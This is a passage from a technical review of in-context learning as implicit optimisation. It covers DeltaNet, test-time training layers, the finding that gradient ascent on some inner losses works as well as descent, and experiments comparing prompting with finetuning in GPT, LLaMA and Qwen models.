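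DeltaNet is therefore linear attention with each value $v_i$ replaced by a "pseudo" value $u_i$, which is the error signal of a squared-error loss. This works with a causal mask because the prediction $S_{i-1}k_i$ uses only earlier tokens. So a designer can build an attention layer whose effective values are errors, even in ordinary text. But these are errors in predicting $v_i$, a vector that the network computes from the token, and $v_i$ need not represent a demonstration's label.

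Yang and colleagues suggest that the residual is why DeltaNet retrieves information from its context better than linear attention does. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet on 100 billion tokens, and it predicted text better than Mamba and GLA, two other designs with a fixed-size memory. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, since Mamba and GLA also have their own mechanisms for forgetting.

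### Linear attention as incomplete least squares

Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, start from the requirement that a sequence layer perform associative recall, rather than from an update. The layer should return $v_i$ when it receives $k_i$. Finding a function that does this is a regression problem, with keys as inputs and values as targets. The designer specifies the layer by choosing how much each key-value pair counts, what kind of function to fit and how to fit it.

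If all pairs count equally and the function is linear, the best matrix after $t$ tokens is

$$M_t=\Big(\sum_{i\le t}v_ik_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\le t}k_ik_i^\top\Big)^{-1},$$

provided there are enough different keys for the inverse to exist. The first factor is the matrix that linear attention uses. The second corrects for keys that overlap or differ in length, and linear attention replaces it with the identity. Wang and colleagues therefore describe linear attention as a crude memory that ignores the covariance between the dimensions of the keys. It is optimal only when the keys all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

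We can apply this to the earlier two-token example, with keys $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and values $(2,0)$ and $(0,3)$. The correction turns the linear attention matrix into the one that fits both pairs:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\3&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The delta rule falls between the two. The results below are for one pass over the pairs, with a step size that fits each new pair exactly.

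| Method | Output for first key | Output for second key | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (2, 3) | (2, 6) | 22 |
| Delta rule | (1, 1.5) | (0, 3) | 3.25 |
| Least squares | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 |

The delta rule gets the second pair right and disturbs the first, because it reduces each pair's loss in turn and not their sum.

If the designer gives older pairs less weight in the inner loss and again leaves out the inverse, the result is gated linear attention or Mamba-2. The missing inverse also helps explain why the outputs of linear attention can grow with the length of the text unless designers normalise them.

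Wang and colleagues describe linear attention as a rough approximation to least squares, while Yang and colleagues describe it as exact online descent on a negative inner product. Both descriptions are correct, because the first batch gradient step from zero is the same for both losses. The groups differ in what they compare the layer with.

### Which key goes with which value

To specify a squared-error loss on keys and values, the designer must also choose which key to pair with each value. Most layers pair a token's value with the same token's key. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* pairs it with the previous token's key, because a model predicting token $t$ has the key of token $t-1$ but not yet that of token $t$.

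In the text "A 7 B 4 A", the key for A retrieves a vector that represents A under the usual pairing, but under the shifted pairing it retrieves the vector for 7, which the model needs to predict 7 after the last A. A layer with the usual pairing can do the same only if an earlier layer has copied information about A into the token 7. Both pairings respect the causal mask, but they define different inner losses, and each works with either squared error or the agreement objective.

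The shift brings the inner loss a little closer to a loss on demonstration labels. If a prompt has "Sentiment:" before each label, the shifted loss trains the memory to predict the value of "positive" from the key of the colon. The target then comes from the label, but as a learned projection of the label token.

The paper also proves that, with a suitably normalised step size, each squared-error step lowers the loss on the pair it uses. It adds that this does not guarantee that the total loss over all the pairs falls or that next-token prediction improves.

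### Small networks as memory

The layers of Sun and colleagues, which they call test-time training layers, have a small network $f$ with weights $W$ in place of the matrix. At each token, the layer takes a gradient step on

$$\ell(W;x_t)=\lVert f(W_Kx_t;W)-W_Vx_t\rVert^2$$

and then outputs $f(W_Qx_t;W)$. The inner network is a linear model in TTT-Linear and a two-layer MLP in TTT-MLP.

In this formula, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are part of the definition of the loss, and only the outer training on next-token prediction changes them. Sun and colleagues chose this design because they preferred not to handcraft the inner task, and they describe the outer loop as selecting a task from a family. The designer therefore chooses squared distance as the form of the loss, but the two quantities it compares depend on the projections learned in the outer loop.

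The inner steps lower the inner loss. In a model with 125 million parameters, a single step reduced the loss on the current token, and the updated weights' advantage over the starting weights grew as the text went on, though the loss never reached zero.

Sun and colleagues also varied how often the layer recomputes its errors with updated weights. If the layer computes every gradient at the starting weights $W_0$, it can process all tokens in parallel, but the errors ignore everything it has learned from the text. They found that this made language modelling worse, and that recomputing the errors more often lowered perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. They chose to recompute every 16 tokens to balance perplexity against speed.

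### A lower inner loss and worse results

Designers have usually explained such layers as memories, in which the inner steps store the keys and values and the query retrieves them. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, tested this explanation on two existing designs, LaCT and ViTTT. LaCT has one version for language and one for view synthesis (generating an image of a scene from a new camera position). ViTTT classifies images. In both designs the inner loss is $-\langle f(k),v\rangle$, the agreement objective with a small network $f$ in place of a matrix.

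They first increased the number of inner gradient steps per update in trained LaCT models. The inner loss fell, as expected, but performance got steadily worse on both language and view synthesis. They argue that if a lower loss meant a more accurate memory, the extra steps should have helped or at least done no harm.

The result shows that the inner loss predicts performance poorly in these models, but it is weaker evidence that they store nothing. Liu and colleagues attribute the worse performance to a mismatch with the rest of the network, which was trained with fewer inner steps. Lowering the agreement objective can also ruin a perfect fit, as in the two-token example, so a memory here could get worse at recall even as its inner loss falls.

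In their second experiment, they reversed the inner updates so that the layer climbed its inner loss, and they retrained every model from scratch. The language model had 760 million parameters and the two image models about 100 million each. In a third experiment, they replaced each token's query with its key.

| Model | Language (perplexity, lower is better) | View synthesis (PSNR, higher is better) | Image classification (accuracy) |
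|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures how closely a generated image matches the real one. Gradient ascent on the inner loss gave slightly better results than gradient descent on two tasks and a slightly worse result on the third, even though it made the inner loss rise during every text.

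Replacing queries with keys made just as little difference. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against retrieval, but it's less decisive than the ascent result, because in a linear memory a token that looks up its own key still receives more from earlier tokens with similar keys.

### How the value projection absorbs the sign

Theorem 5.1 of Liu and colleagues explains why ascent works. Suppose the inner network ends in a linear layer without a bias, so that $f(x)=W\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ stands for everything before the last layer. After one gradient step with key $k$, the output for a query $q$ is

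$$o=\big(W_t+g_t\,\phi_t(k)^\top\big)\,\phi_{t+1}(q),\qquad g_t=-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_t(k)} .$$

The resulting layer has the form of linear attention, with $\phi_t(k)$ as the key, $\phi_{t+1}(q)$ as the query and the error signal $g_t$ as the value. The subscripts on $\phi$ differ because the step can also change the earlier layers. Further theorems extend this result to many tokens and to momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next.

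For the agreement objective, $g_t=\eta v_t$, and ascent changes this to $-\eta v_t$. Since $v_t=W_Vx_t$, the outer training can restore the original update by learning $-W_V$ instead of $W_V$. This cancels the sign change exactly for the whole inner network, because ascending $-\langle f(k),v\rangle$ is the same as descending $-\langle f(k),-v\rangle$.

Suppose two layers each have an inner model with a single weight that starts at 0, and both use a key of 1 and a learning rate of 1. The first layer gets a value of 2, and descent moves its weight to 2 and lowers its inner loss to −4. The second gets a value of −2, and ascent also moves its weight to 2 but raises its inner loss to 4. The two layers then give the same answer to every query, so nobody could tell from their outputs which one had lowered its loss.

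Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, proves a related equivalence that keeps the values unchanged and instead reverses the signs of the inner network's initial last-layer weights and of the matrix applied to its output. Hu also notes that independently trained models need not reach matching solutions, so the symmetry allows equal performance but doesn't guarantee it. In the ViTTT code that Hu inspected, the ascent option switches only one of the layer's two branches to ascent, while the other still descends.

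However, the theorem does not rule out the memory explanation. It also covers squared error, where $g_t$ contains a residual, as in DeltaNet. A layer can therefore have the form of linear attention and still write residuals and store associations.

An ablation by Liu and colleagues is better evidence that the inner optimisation matters little in these designs. They simplified the models step by step until only linear attention remained. Updating just the last layer of LaCT's inner network improved perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93. After they also removed weight normalisation, the inner MLP, learned step sizes and momentum, perplexity was still 15.97. Only the last change, removing a procedure that makes the directions of each update more equal in size, raised it noticeably, to 16.80. On images, linear attention was 0.2 points below the original model in view synthesis and 0.2 percentage points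 above it in classification.

Liu and colleagues restrict their claims to inner losses on keys and values and to inner networks with a linear, bias-free last layer. They exclude layers that use the model's task loss, such as next-token prediction, as the inner loss. In those layers the target comes from the text, so a learned projection couldn't reverse its sign. They expect the results to extend to other key–value designs but tested only LaCT and ViTTT, which both use the one loss for which the cancellation is exact.

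### Squared error and the missing symmetry

With squared error, the error signal is $\eta(v-f(k))$. Ascent turns it into $\eta(f(k)-v)$, and reversing the value projection then gives $\eta(v+f(k))$. This restores the target's sign, but the layer now adds its prediction instead of subtracting it. With a key of 1, a value of 2 and a learning rate of ½, repeated descent from zero gives outputs of 1, 1.5 and 1.75, which approach the value. Ascent with the reversed projection also gives 1 at the first step, because the initial prediction is zero, but then gives 2.5 and 4.75.

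Hu tested this on a small classifier with a squared-error inner loss and eight classes, training it from scratch once with inner descent and once with inner ascent. Over three runs, descent reached 79.5% accuracy and ascent 70.4%. The outer training compensated for much of the reversal but not all of it, as the algebra would suggest. The task is small and synthetic, and nobody has reported the same comparison for a language model with this loss.

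The released versions of TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP complicate matters because they don't use plain squared error. Their code normalises the inner network's output before comparing it with the target. At the start of training, this gives the output a mean of zero and a fixed length. Write $\hat z$ for the normalised output and $v'$ for the target, which in this code is $v-k$. Then

$$\tfrac12\lVert\hat z-v'\rVert^2=\tfrac12\lVert\hat z\rVert^2-\hat z\cdot v'+\tfrac12\lVert v'\rVert^2 .$$

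The first and last terms don't change with the weights, so only the middle one affects the gradient. The code defines the loss as squared error, but it therefore begins as an agreement objective on normalised outputs. Hu proves the corresponding result for the gradient, showing that the prediction's own contribution cancels except for a tiny numerical constant.

This version can still correct errors in direction, but not in length, because differentiating through the normalisation removes the part of the target that lies along the current output. If the output already points in the right direction, the step is zero.

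During training, the normalisation acquires a separate scale for each entry, and the cancellation is no longer complete. In three trained models, Hu found that the prediction's contribution was on average 25% to 32% as large as the whole inner gradient. Hu then changed the inner gradients of two TTT-Linear models as they processed roughly 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*, leaving all slow weights fixed. The table gives their perplexities.

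| Change to the inner gradient | 760 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Prediction's contribution removed | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Set to zero | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Sign reversed | 2,596 | 1,530 |

The models clearly depend on their fast weights, since perplexity more than quadrupled when these stopped changing. Removing the prediction raised perplexity by only 3%. This understates the value of error correction, because the remaining gradient still responds to errors in direction. A novel may also have few places where one stored value must replace another, and the test didn't look for them.

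Hu's disastrous result from reversing the sign doesn't conflict with Liu and colleagues' result. Hu reversed the updates in already-trained models, whose other weights had adapted to descent, whereas Liu and colleagues let the whole network adapt to ascent.

These results are evidence against inferring a purpose from the name of an inner loss. LaCT works about as well with gradient ascent on its inner loss as with descent, and the squared error in TTT-Linear starts out as something else. In both, outer training determines what the keys and values represent, and it optimizes only the final output. Finding out what such a layer does requires looking at the update the code computes and then testing the behaviour in question.

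### When fitting the inner loss helps

Designers can accept most of this and still defend their approach. Sun and colleagues claimed only that training would make the inner task useful, not that the task had a meaning of its own. On this view, the loss is a way of choosing an update rule, which affects how a layer replaces stored values. A layer with the delta rule can replace an old value in one write, while a purely additive layer has to cancel it by some other means. Wang and colleagues add that models with better associative recall also tend to be better language models, which gives designers a reason to want an accurate memory.

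*OSDN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a better fit improves recall. It adds a preconditioner to DeltaNet that adjusts the step size separately for each entry of the key. In models with 340 million parameters, recall of information from the prompt improved by 32%. A measure of the inner error remaining when a prompt is repeated fell from 0.537 to 0.433.

With 1.3 billion parameters, the same measure fell further, from 0.432 to 0.265, but perplexity and the average scores on common-sense and long-text benchmarks stayed level with DeltaNet's. So the inner loss seems to affect the ability it describes but to have little effect on language modelling in general. Zhou and colleagues kept the delta rule's residual throughout, so their result doesn't contradict the one for LaCT, whose loss has no residual.

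*GradMem* (2026) provides the clearest counterexample to the finding that more inner steps do harm. It writes a text into a memory by gradient descent on the error in reconstructing the text's tokens. When the model had to recall the value stored with a given key, more steps lowered the inner loss and produced more answers that were exactly correct. The loss fell on the value tokens and hardly changed on the key tokens, which serve only as cues. The inner targets are the text's own tokens, and some of these are also the answers to the task. In LaCT, the targets are vectors from a learned projection, and a lower loss on them need not improve the model's answers.

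## Tests on pretrained language models

Unlike test-time training layers, GPT and Llama have no inner loss written into their code, so researchers have to propose one and check whether a prompt changes the model as a gradient step on that loss would. Most have proposed next-token cross-entropy, the loss used to train the model. They give one copy of a model some demonstrations in its prompt, finetune another copy on the same demonstrations, and compare the two.

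This loss is a fair candidate because researchers can specify it before seeing what the prompt does, so a close match would be informative. A mismatch is harder to interpret because it could result from the choice of weights to finetune, the learning rate or the number of steps, rather than from the loss itself.

### Prompting and finetuning in two GPT models

Dai and colleagues ran the first such comparison on GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They used six classification tasks: three on sentiment, and one each on whether a sentence was subjective, what topic a news story covered, and whether one statement followed from another. Each prompt contained up to 32 demonstrations.

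They made finetuning resemble prompting as closely as they could, changing only the key and value matrices and taking one gradient step per demonstration, in the same order as in the prompt. The loss covered every token of the formatted example, so most of its terms were for the words of the review or news story and only a few were for the label.

The two procedures still differ inside the head. Suppose attention is linear and finetuning changes only $W_V$. Its update is then a sum of outer products $e_i\,x_i'^\top$, where $x'_i$ is the vector of demonstration token $i$ and $e_i$ is the error signal that reaches its value from the model's output. If $x_j$ and $k_j$ are the vectors and keys of the unlabelled input's tokens, the two procedures add the following to the head's output:

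$$\text{prompting: }\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q),\qquad \text{finetuning: }\sum_i e_i\,(x'_i\cdot s),\quad s=\sum_j x_j\,(k_j\cdot q).$$

Both are sums over demonstration tokens, but they contain different vectors with different weights. The algebra does not imply that they agree, so an experiment is worth running.

Prompting worked better than finetuning. For the larger model, average accuracy over the six tasks was 54% without demonstrations, 67% after finetuning and 76% with a prompt. Dai and colleagues then compared the two procedures in four ways:

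- **Predictions.** Among the examples that finetuning corrected, they counted how many the prompt also corrected. The averages were 86% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.
- **Attention outputs.** At each layer, they recorded how prompting and finetuning each changed the attention output at the last token. They took the cosine similarity of the two changes and averaged it over layers.
- **Attention to the unlabelled input.** They compared the last token's scores, before the softmax, under prompting with those of the finetuned model. The baseline was the same comparison with the model before finetuning.
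- **Attention to the demonstrations.** They ranked the demonstration tokens by how much attention they received from the last token. For finetuning, which leaves no demonstrations to attend to, they used inner products between the last token's query and the queries recorded during training.

The table gives the average scores for the last three measures. The baselines for the first and third rows use random changes and random attention weights.

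| Measure | 1.3B baseline | 1.3B finetuned | 2.7B baseline | 2.7B finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention outputs (cosine) | 0.002 | 0.186 | −0.001 | 0.225 |
| Attention to the unlabelled input (cosine) | 0.338 | 0.442 | 0.355 | 0.434 |
| Attention to the demonstrations (rank correlation) | 0.000 | 0.193 | 0.000 | 0.214 |

Dai and colleagues call these results strong evidence that in-context learning is implicit finetuning. The scores beat their baselines on average, but the baselines are easy to beat, because two procedures that both make the right label more likely should move the last token's representation in somewhat similar directions, whatever their mechanisms. The similarity is also small. At a cosine of 0.225, about 5% of the squared length of the prompt's effect lies along the finetuning direction.

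Much of the agreement in predictions, though it looks more impressive, follows from the model's accuracy with the prompt. On the SST-2 film reviews, the larger model was wrong on 28.6% of examples without demonstrations and on 5% with them. The demonstrations must therefore have corrected at least 82% of the original mistakes, even if their effect had nothing in common with finetuning.

Optimisers often use momentum, so Dai and colleagues also extended the analogy by adding a decaying average of past values to each attention output. In a model with 350 million parameters, this lowered perplexity on long texts from 15.14 to 15.02 and raised average in-context accuracy from 51.9% to 54.7%. They count the gain as further support for the analogy. They also mention a simpler explanation, that the extra term favours recent tokens, which is already known to help language models.

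### A similarity score that unrelated changes can reach

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the smaller model and found a flaw in the main score. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length 1 before subtracting the output without demonstrations, so part of that output remains in both of the changes being compared.

A three-dimensional version of their calculation shows the effect. Let the output without demonstrations be $(1,0,0)$. Prompting adds $(0,\sqrt3,0)$ and finetuning adds $(0,0,\sqrt3)$. The two changes are at right angles, so their cosine similarity should be zero. But both new outputs have length 2, and after scaling the changes become

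$$\Big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},0\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad\Big(-\tfrac12,0,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big).$$

The two vectors each have length 1 and their inner product is $\tfrac14$, so two unrelated changes score 0.25. More generally, if each change is $a$ times as long as the original output, the score is $\tfrac12\big(1-1/\sqrt{1+a^2}\big)$. When $a$ is about 1.24, the score is 0.186, the value Dai and colleagues reported for this model.

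The real changes may still be related. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the average score fell from 0.187 to 0.102 but stayed above zero. They also corrected the comparison of attention to the unlabelled input. The original compared raw attention scores, which can look alike because neither procedure has changed them much. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in those scores instead and got 0.267.

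They then asked how untrained models would score. Such a model can't learn from its prompt, so any similarity between its responses to prompting and finetuning must come from something other than a learned procedure. One control was entirely untrained. Another kept the trained embeddings and normalisation layers, with everything else untrained. These are the averages over the five tasks they used, with the corrected measures:

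| Model | Changes in attention outputs | Changes in attention to the input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.086 | 0.220 |
| Trained embeddings and normalisation only | 0.124 | 0.102 |
| Untrained | 0.088 | 0.150 |

On attention outputs, the trained model did no better than the untrained ones. Deutch and colleagues call this strong evidence against the finetuning account. It at least removes the support the score had seemed to give that account, since the score can't distinguish a model that learns in context from one that doesn't. But it doesn't show that the trained model does something else. The trained model also kept an advantage on attention to the input, though on two of the five tasks an untrained model scored slightly higher.

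### Cross-entropy at every layer

Ordinary finetuning also breaks layer causality, because it updates each layer using error signals from later layers, which have not yet run when in-context learning reaches that layer. Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a loss that each layer could evaluate from its own output.

Language models turn their final hidden state into a prediction by normalising it and multiplying it by an output matrix with one row per vocabulary token. Earlier work had found that the same operation often gives sensible predictions when applied to middle layers. If $U$ stands for this operation and $h_i^\ell$ is the attention output of layer $\ell$ at token $i$, the loss at that token is

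$$\mathcal L=\sum_{\ell}\text{cross-entropy}\big(U(h_i^\ell),\ \text{token } i+1\big).$$

Layer-causal gradient descent blocks gradients from passing between layers, so each layer's weights change only to reduce that layer's own term. The method was applied one token at a time.

This is the most specific candidate for an inner loss that anyone has tested on a pretrained model in this way. One can write it down before seeing the update, and the label tokens enter it as targets, along with all the other tokens. It also predicts a particular error signal. Leave out the normalisation, let $u_w$ be the output matrix's row for token $w$, and let $p_w$ be the probability that the layer gives it. The signal at the attention output is then

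$$e=\eta\Big(u_{\text{next}}-\sum_w p_w\,u_w\Big).$$

Suppose the next token is "positive" and the layer splits its probability between "positive" and "negative". If the split is even, the signal is $0.5\,\eta\,(u_{\text{positive}}-u_{\text{negative}})$. If "positive" gets 90%, the signal is a fifth as large. So this loss contains a real residual, which one could in principle look for in the model's value vectors.

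Deutch and colleagues didn't look there. They finetuned the 1.3-billion-parameter model with the new loss and measured its similarity to prompting over the six tasks:

| Measure | Ordinary finetuning | Layer by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention outputs, original score | 0.187 | 0.279 |
| Changes in attention outputs, corrected | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| Attention to the input, original score | 0.435 | 0.283 |
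| Changes in attention to the input | 0.267 | 0.336 |

Both corrected scores rose on every task except news topics. This is mild evidence that a loss computed inside each layer describes the prompt's effect better than one computed at the end. But a cosine of 0.167 leaves about 97% of the squared length of the prompt's effect unexplained. The new method also produced much larger gradients, and Deutch and colleagues couldn't rule out that this raised the scores. They used the same learning rates for both methods. Their untrained controls used only ordinary finetuning, so we can't tell how much of the improvement under the layer-by-layer loss depends on training.

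The two kinds of finetuning changed the model in different directions, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.2 on most tasks. The layer-by-layer loss is therefore a separate hypothesis rather than an approximation to ordinary finetuning. It also isn't quite a mechanism, because Deutch and colleagues chose it for simplicity and acknowledge that a single attention layer could not plausibly compute the derivative of the softmax, which is part of the loss's gradient.

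### What the constructions say about real models

Shen and colleagues separate two hypotheses that earlier work tended to conflate. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues showed this for linear regression by constructing such weights. The second is that the equivalence holds for any weights produced by ordinary pretraining and for any well-defined task. Constructed weights give no direct evidence for the second hypothesis. Neither do small models trained only on regression prompts, because they learn a fixed pattern of inputs and labels from one narrow family of tasks. Dherin and colleagues used models of this kind when they found a close match between implicit updates and finetuning.

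A single counterexample would refute a claim about all pretrained models and all tasks, and Shen and colleagues concede that such a claim may be too strong. Most of their experiments would not rule out the weaker claim that some models take gradient steps on some tasks.

They first compared the constructed weights with those of the language model LLaMA-7B. If the input and the label each had LLaMA's width of 4,096, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, as would about 75% of those in the value matrix. LLaMA had a far lower share of near-zero entries.

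This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the number of zeros depends on the coordinates. Take the matrix that keeps the first entry of a vector and erases the second, and rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

Pretrained weights lack the zeros found in the constructed weights, but applying the same rotation to all of a linear attention layer's tokens and weights doesn't change what it computes. There is no reason to expect pretraining to put inputs and labels in separate, aligned slots. Rank would be a better quantity to compare because rotation doesn't change it, and the constructed key matrix has only half of full rank.

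Shen and colleagues also examined GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, at several points late in its pretraining. Its in-context accuracy stayed nearly constant while its weights kept changing. They conclude that no single setting of the weights can explain the ability, which is reasonable, but many different settings can implement the same algorithm. They also object that the step size in von Oswald and colleagues' construction requires dividing by the number of demonstrations, which the constructed layer isn't given. Softmax attention partly addresses this because its attention weights always sum to one.

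### Demonstration order and output probabilities

A more general test is to change the order of the demonstrations. A full-batch gradient step does not depend on order, so if a model's in-context learning were equivalent to such a step, its predictions would not depend on order either.

Shen and colleagues tested how the order of demonstrations affects LLaMA-7B when it classifies news topics, using ten orders of the same eight demonstrations. They calculated how much the probability of each vocabulary token varied between orders. The probabilities varied much more with prompting than with full-batch gradient descent. They also varied more with prompting than with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, a common optimiser, even though both can depend on order. The pattern was the same for Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

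Deutch and colleagues reply that taking the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did, can avoid the objection. Shen and colleagues' results for stochastic gradient descent do not rule this out. They finetuned for 200 passes over the demonstrations and measured every 20 passes, and the influence of order faded as training went on. A forward pass goes through the prompt once, so the relevant comparison is with a single pass over the demonstrations, which they did not measure.

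They also directly compared the output probabilities from prompting and finetuning on four tasks. For finetuning, they used the same one to eight demonstrations as in the prompt and tried four learning rates. The loss was computed on the label alone, which is closer to the losses in the theoretical work than Dai and colleagues' version. They measured how many of the ten most probable tokens the two methods shared and how similar those tokens' probabilities were. Prompting and finetuning agreed less than two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders did. The gap remained when they finetuned only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, where earlier work suggested an implicit model might be. It was also about the same for models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

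After finetuning on eight examples, LLaMA-7B reached only 42% accuracy on news topics and 49% on SST-2. With 512 examples, these figures rose to 69% and 75%. Shen and colleagues attribute the low accuracy with eight examples to overfitting, which 200 passes over so few examples would encourage. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, so at one implicit step per layer it could take at most 32 steps in context, compared with the 200 passes used in finetuning.

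Shen and colleagues also compared finetuned models with one another, at different learning rates and stages of training, and most pairs shared few of their top tokens. This makes the output gap harder to interpret, because two runs of gradient descent on the same loss would also fail the test. Low agreement with prompting shows that these particular runs don't reproduce prompting's outputs, but it doesn't rule out that another gradient-based procedure would.

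With one demonstration, some version of finetuning always came close to the prompted model's accuracy. But the best version differed between tasks, and its output probabilities still didn't match the prompted model's.

### How far the objections reach

Most of these objections apply only to finetuning the model itself. Deutch and colleagues point out that Dai and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues use "gradient descent" for different things. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the gradient passes through a whole transformer. The regression work instead uses the gradient of a small, usually linear model whose predictions the attention layers compute. Such a model needs no information from later layers, so it avoids the problem with backward error signals. The output gaps also provide little evidence about it, because finetuning one value matrix on next-token loss isn't the same as updating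 a linear model held in the activations.

Order sensitivity is a broader test because it doesn't depend on the loss. A full-batch step ignores the order of the examples whether the loss is squared error, cross-entropy or the agreement objective. Pretrained models are sensitive to order, so they can't be taking such a step on the demonstrations as fixed training examples, whatever the loss. The two remaining possibilities are that the model processes examples in sequence, or that a deeper layer takes a full-batch step on keys and values that already reflect the order because of the causal mask.

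The result for untrained models applies to the method of measurement, so anyone who uses a similarity score to support a different inner loss will need the same control.

### Newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have repeated parts of this work on more recent models. They help narrow down what an inner loss would have to explain, but none of them measures such a loss directly, for example by checking whether a layer's implicit step lowers a stated loss on the demonstrations.

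Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025, *IA2*) compared prompting and finetuning in Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They finetuned on the demonstrations until training converged, then compared the attention outputs at the answer tokens. These had low cosine similarity, especially in the middle layers. The low scores are stronger evidence that the two procedures differ than a low similarity between the changes they make would be, because the comparison used raw outputs, and anything both procedures leave unchanged should raise the similarity.

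Their next experiment gives more evidence about the loss. They trained a model to produce, without demonstrations, the same attention outputs it had produced with them, and then finetuned it in the ordinary way. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on SST-2 with four examples. Calibration error measures how far the model's confidence differs from its accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
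|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 85.4% | 0.13 |
| Ordinary finetuning | 65.2% | 0.22 |
| Matching attention outputs only | 82.7% | 0.28 |
| Matching, then finetuning | 90.4% | 0.06 |

So some change to the weights can come close to the prompt's accuracy, but ordinary finetuning with next-token loss on the same examples didn't produce it. That failure is therefore evidence against that loss, or the way people minimise it, more than against describing a prompt as a weight update. However, matching alone did not reproduce the prompt's calibration.

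In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B demonstrations similar to each test input. They compared the models' predictions with those of two simpler methods that used the same demonstrations: logistic regression, which minimises cross-entropy on the labels, and a simple vote among the labels. The language models agreed slightly more often with the vote than with logistic regression.

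They take this as evidence that attention is closer to a nearest-neighbour method than to gradient descent. But the first gradient step from zero is itself a similarity-weighted vote, so the result is at most evidence that attention does not resemble training the classifier for longer. The classifier also used sentence embeddings from a separate model, which may differ greatly from the representations the language models attend to. On some tasks, the demonstrations were not the main source of the answers. With ten demonstrations on SST-2, the vote and logistic regression reached 72% and 73%, while the language models reached 90% to 93%.

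Kaneko and Baldwin tested prompts that contain scores in place of labels. As they increased the number of scored examples from 2 to 32, each example's effect on its own log-probability shrank roughly in proportion to one over the number of examples. A gradient step that averaged the examples' gradients would produce this pattern, but softmax attention would dilute each example's influence in much the same way without computing any gradient. Attention also correlated with the scores, at 0.46 to 0.71 in each model's most responsive layer.

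### Looking for an error signal

The most direct evidence on residuals comes from psycholinguistics. English speakers can say "gave her a book" or "gave a book to her", and how often they use each construction depends on the verb. People tend to reuse a construction they have just encountered, especially when it was unexpected for its verb. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024) found this inverse frequency effect in language models in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*.

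A loss with a residual would produce this effect. If a model gives the "to" construction a probability of 0.2 after one verb and 0.9 after another, the cross-entropy errors are 0.8 and 0.1, so the first example should change the model much more. The agreement objective has no prediction to subtract, so it doesn't explain the difference. Testing the value vectors requires keeping the target fixed while varying how well the model predicts it. This comparison nearly does that, but the verb changes too. A model could have stored each verb's preference during pretraining and could respond to unusual combinations without calculating an error from the prompt. It could also be doing Bayesian inference, in which surprising evidence can have a larger effect too.

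Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) then studied the models' hidden states in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*. They gave Llama models several sentences with the same verb and construction and recorded the hidden state at the next sentence's verb. They averaged such states to get a steering vector, which they added to the model's hidden state as it processed a new sentence without any context. They report detailed results for Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers. From layer 15 onwards, the vectors made the model favour the construction they came from.

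To look for an error signal, they defined $e=b-s$, where $b$ is the verb's preference, between 0 and 1, for the "to" construction, and $s$ is 1 if the example used that construction and 0 if it used the other. They found a direction in the steering vectors that tracked $e$. Moving a vector along this direction changed the model's preferences by graded amounts, as an error-driven update would.

Unedited vectors from verbs that already favoured the "to" construction instead pushed the model further towards it, the reverse of the inverse frequency effect. The hidden states therefore contain something like an error, and changing it can affect the output, but adding the vectors doesn't reproduce the error-driven behaviour that the full prompt produces. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the missing part may work more like a weight update than like a vector added to the hidden state. However, they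 recorded states only at the verb, before the words that reveal which construction the sentence will use, so the signal may appear at a later token. Their measure of error also depends heavily on $s$, which alone determines its sign, so some of what they edited may have been a record of the construction itself.
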